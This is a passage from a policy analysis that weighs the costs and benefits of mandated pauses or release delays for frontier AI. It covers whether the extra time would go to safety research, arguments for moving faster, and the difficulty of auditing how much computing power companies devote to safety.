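This calculation leaves out several things that favour delay. Extinction would count as a much greater loss if future generations were included. People would also keep benefiting from existing models during the wait. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's capabilities are enough for years of innovation and growth, in discussing the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development for a couple of years.

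Other omitted factors weaken the case for delay. If Chinese developers kept going, an American delay might only change who causes the catastrophe. A rule that prevented only disasters that kill thousands of people would also justify much less delay than one that prevented extinction.

The calculation also looks more precise than its inputs justify. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises catastrophe estimates that seem exact but rest on doubtful assumptions, and recommends examining how a disaster would happen. This is a good reason not to use the calculation to choose between a 60-day and a 90-day rule, but a weaker reason to ignore probabilities altogether, because anyone who says a delay is not worth it has already assumed something about how much danger it would prevent.

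### Whether the extra time goes to safety

A delay makes AI safer only if someone uses the time for safety work. Amodei's claim about an extra year or two is conditional on developers using that time "to advance alignment".

A delay can also do harm, because the world is exposed to each generation of dangerous models for longer. Under Gan's main assumptions, the benefit of the extra safety knowledge is more than five times this harm. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, the harm exceeds the benefit.

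Some economists therefore argue for speed. Gan cites work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, which finds that faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still is itself dangerous. Their argument is strongest if better AI eventually makes AI safe, and weaker if each new model adds more danger than protection, as Gan assumes for most of the dangerous period.

The type of rule affects how companies use the delay. A developer's researchers can keep working on the next model during a release review, and they can still use older models for that work during a waiting period before internal use. Neither rule by itself requires more safety research. If pacing becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues would instead give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

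Requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety would address the problem most directly, but it would be hard to enforce. A company could label ordinary research as safety work, and some real safety research also makes models more capable. An auditor could not settle such disputes from existing records. Anthropic plans its computing power as a single pool rather than by individual workload, and its 6 per cent figure relied on approximate labels from a single week. An auditor could check whether a delay had led to more safety research only if the company first labelled its work consistently.
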